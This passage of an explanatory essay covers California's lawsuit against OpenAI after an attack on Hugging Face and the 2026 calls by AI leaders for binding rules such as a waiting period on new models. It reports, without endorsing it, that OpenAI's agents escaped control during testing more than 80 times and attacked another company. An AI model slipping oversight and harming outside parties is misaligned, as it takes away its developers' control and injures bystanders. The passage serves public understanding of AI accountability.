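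However, misleading statements are only one of the grounds. The legal claims include unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community as a whole (Vinyas, 2026, *Vinyas's Shortform*). They do not include a violation of SB 53. Bonta would have a case on the other grounds even if OpenAI had never promised anything, because he argues that testing dangerous models with poor safeguards is itself unlawful.

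Those other claims are worth bringing because deception law fits best when customers believed a promise and were harmed as a result, as ChatGPT's users allegedly were in many of the suits that other states have brought. The Florida Attorney General, for instance, accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. Hugging Face was harmed whether or not it had ever read OpenAI's assurances. Many of the people whom AI safety pledges are meant to protect are likewise bystanders who have bought nothing from the company.

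The possible penalty is hard to estimate because it depends on how the court counts violations. California can ask for $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit company. OpenAI has admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could instead count every customer who saw a misleading statement, which would make the total far larger. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI surrender profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which would probably matter more than the fines.

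An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that California's suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The attorney general's investigation has already found about three times as many incidents as OpenAI had publicly disclosed, which Xinhua puts at 27. OpenAI also had the highest score for public evidence in the study by Wang and colleagues. The incidents came after the study's cut-off, so the score may have been right at the time, but the suit shows how little a company's publications may reveal about what happens in its test environments. Even a state with the power to demand documents had trouble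 getting them, and Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

### Calls for binding rules

In 2026 people inside the AI companies began asking for laws. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Forlini reports that Altman also asked for federal regulation and for the government's help in reaching a slowdown treaty with China.

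In November, Amodei proposed legislation in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block risky training, and a company with a much stronger new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The waiting period resembles the promise Anthropic dropped in February, but would be shorter and would also bind Anthropic's rivals.

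David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control, according to Axios. His concern is plausible, because large developers can afford compulsory tests and resident evaluators more easily than a newcomer can, and their staff would know more about AI than most of the officials writing the rules. But the waiting period would apply to whichever company had the strongest model, so it seems an odd rule for a market leader to propose for its own benefit. It might still help a leader that expected its competitors to overtake it.

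Asking for a law is much easier than obeying one. ExxonMobil supported a carbon tax for years while one of its lobbyists privately called that support a talking point. The AI leaders have at least gone further than the American companies in South Africa, which praised Sullivan's code but fought the bills that would have made it compulsory. How they treat particular bills is a better test. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, while OpenAI opposed it and supported a stronger version only after its own agents attacked another company. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has also helped fund Leading the Future, a political group whose first target was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act.
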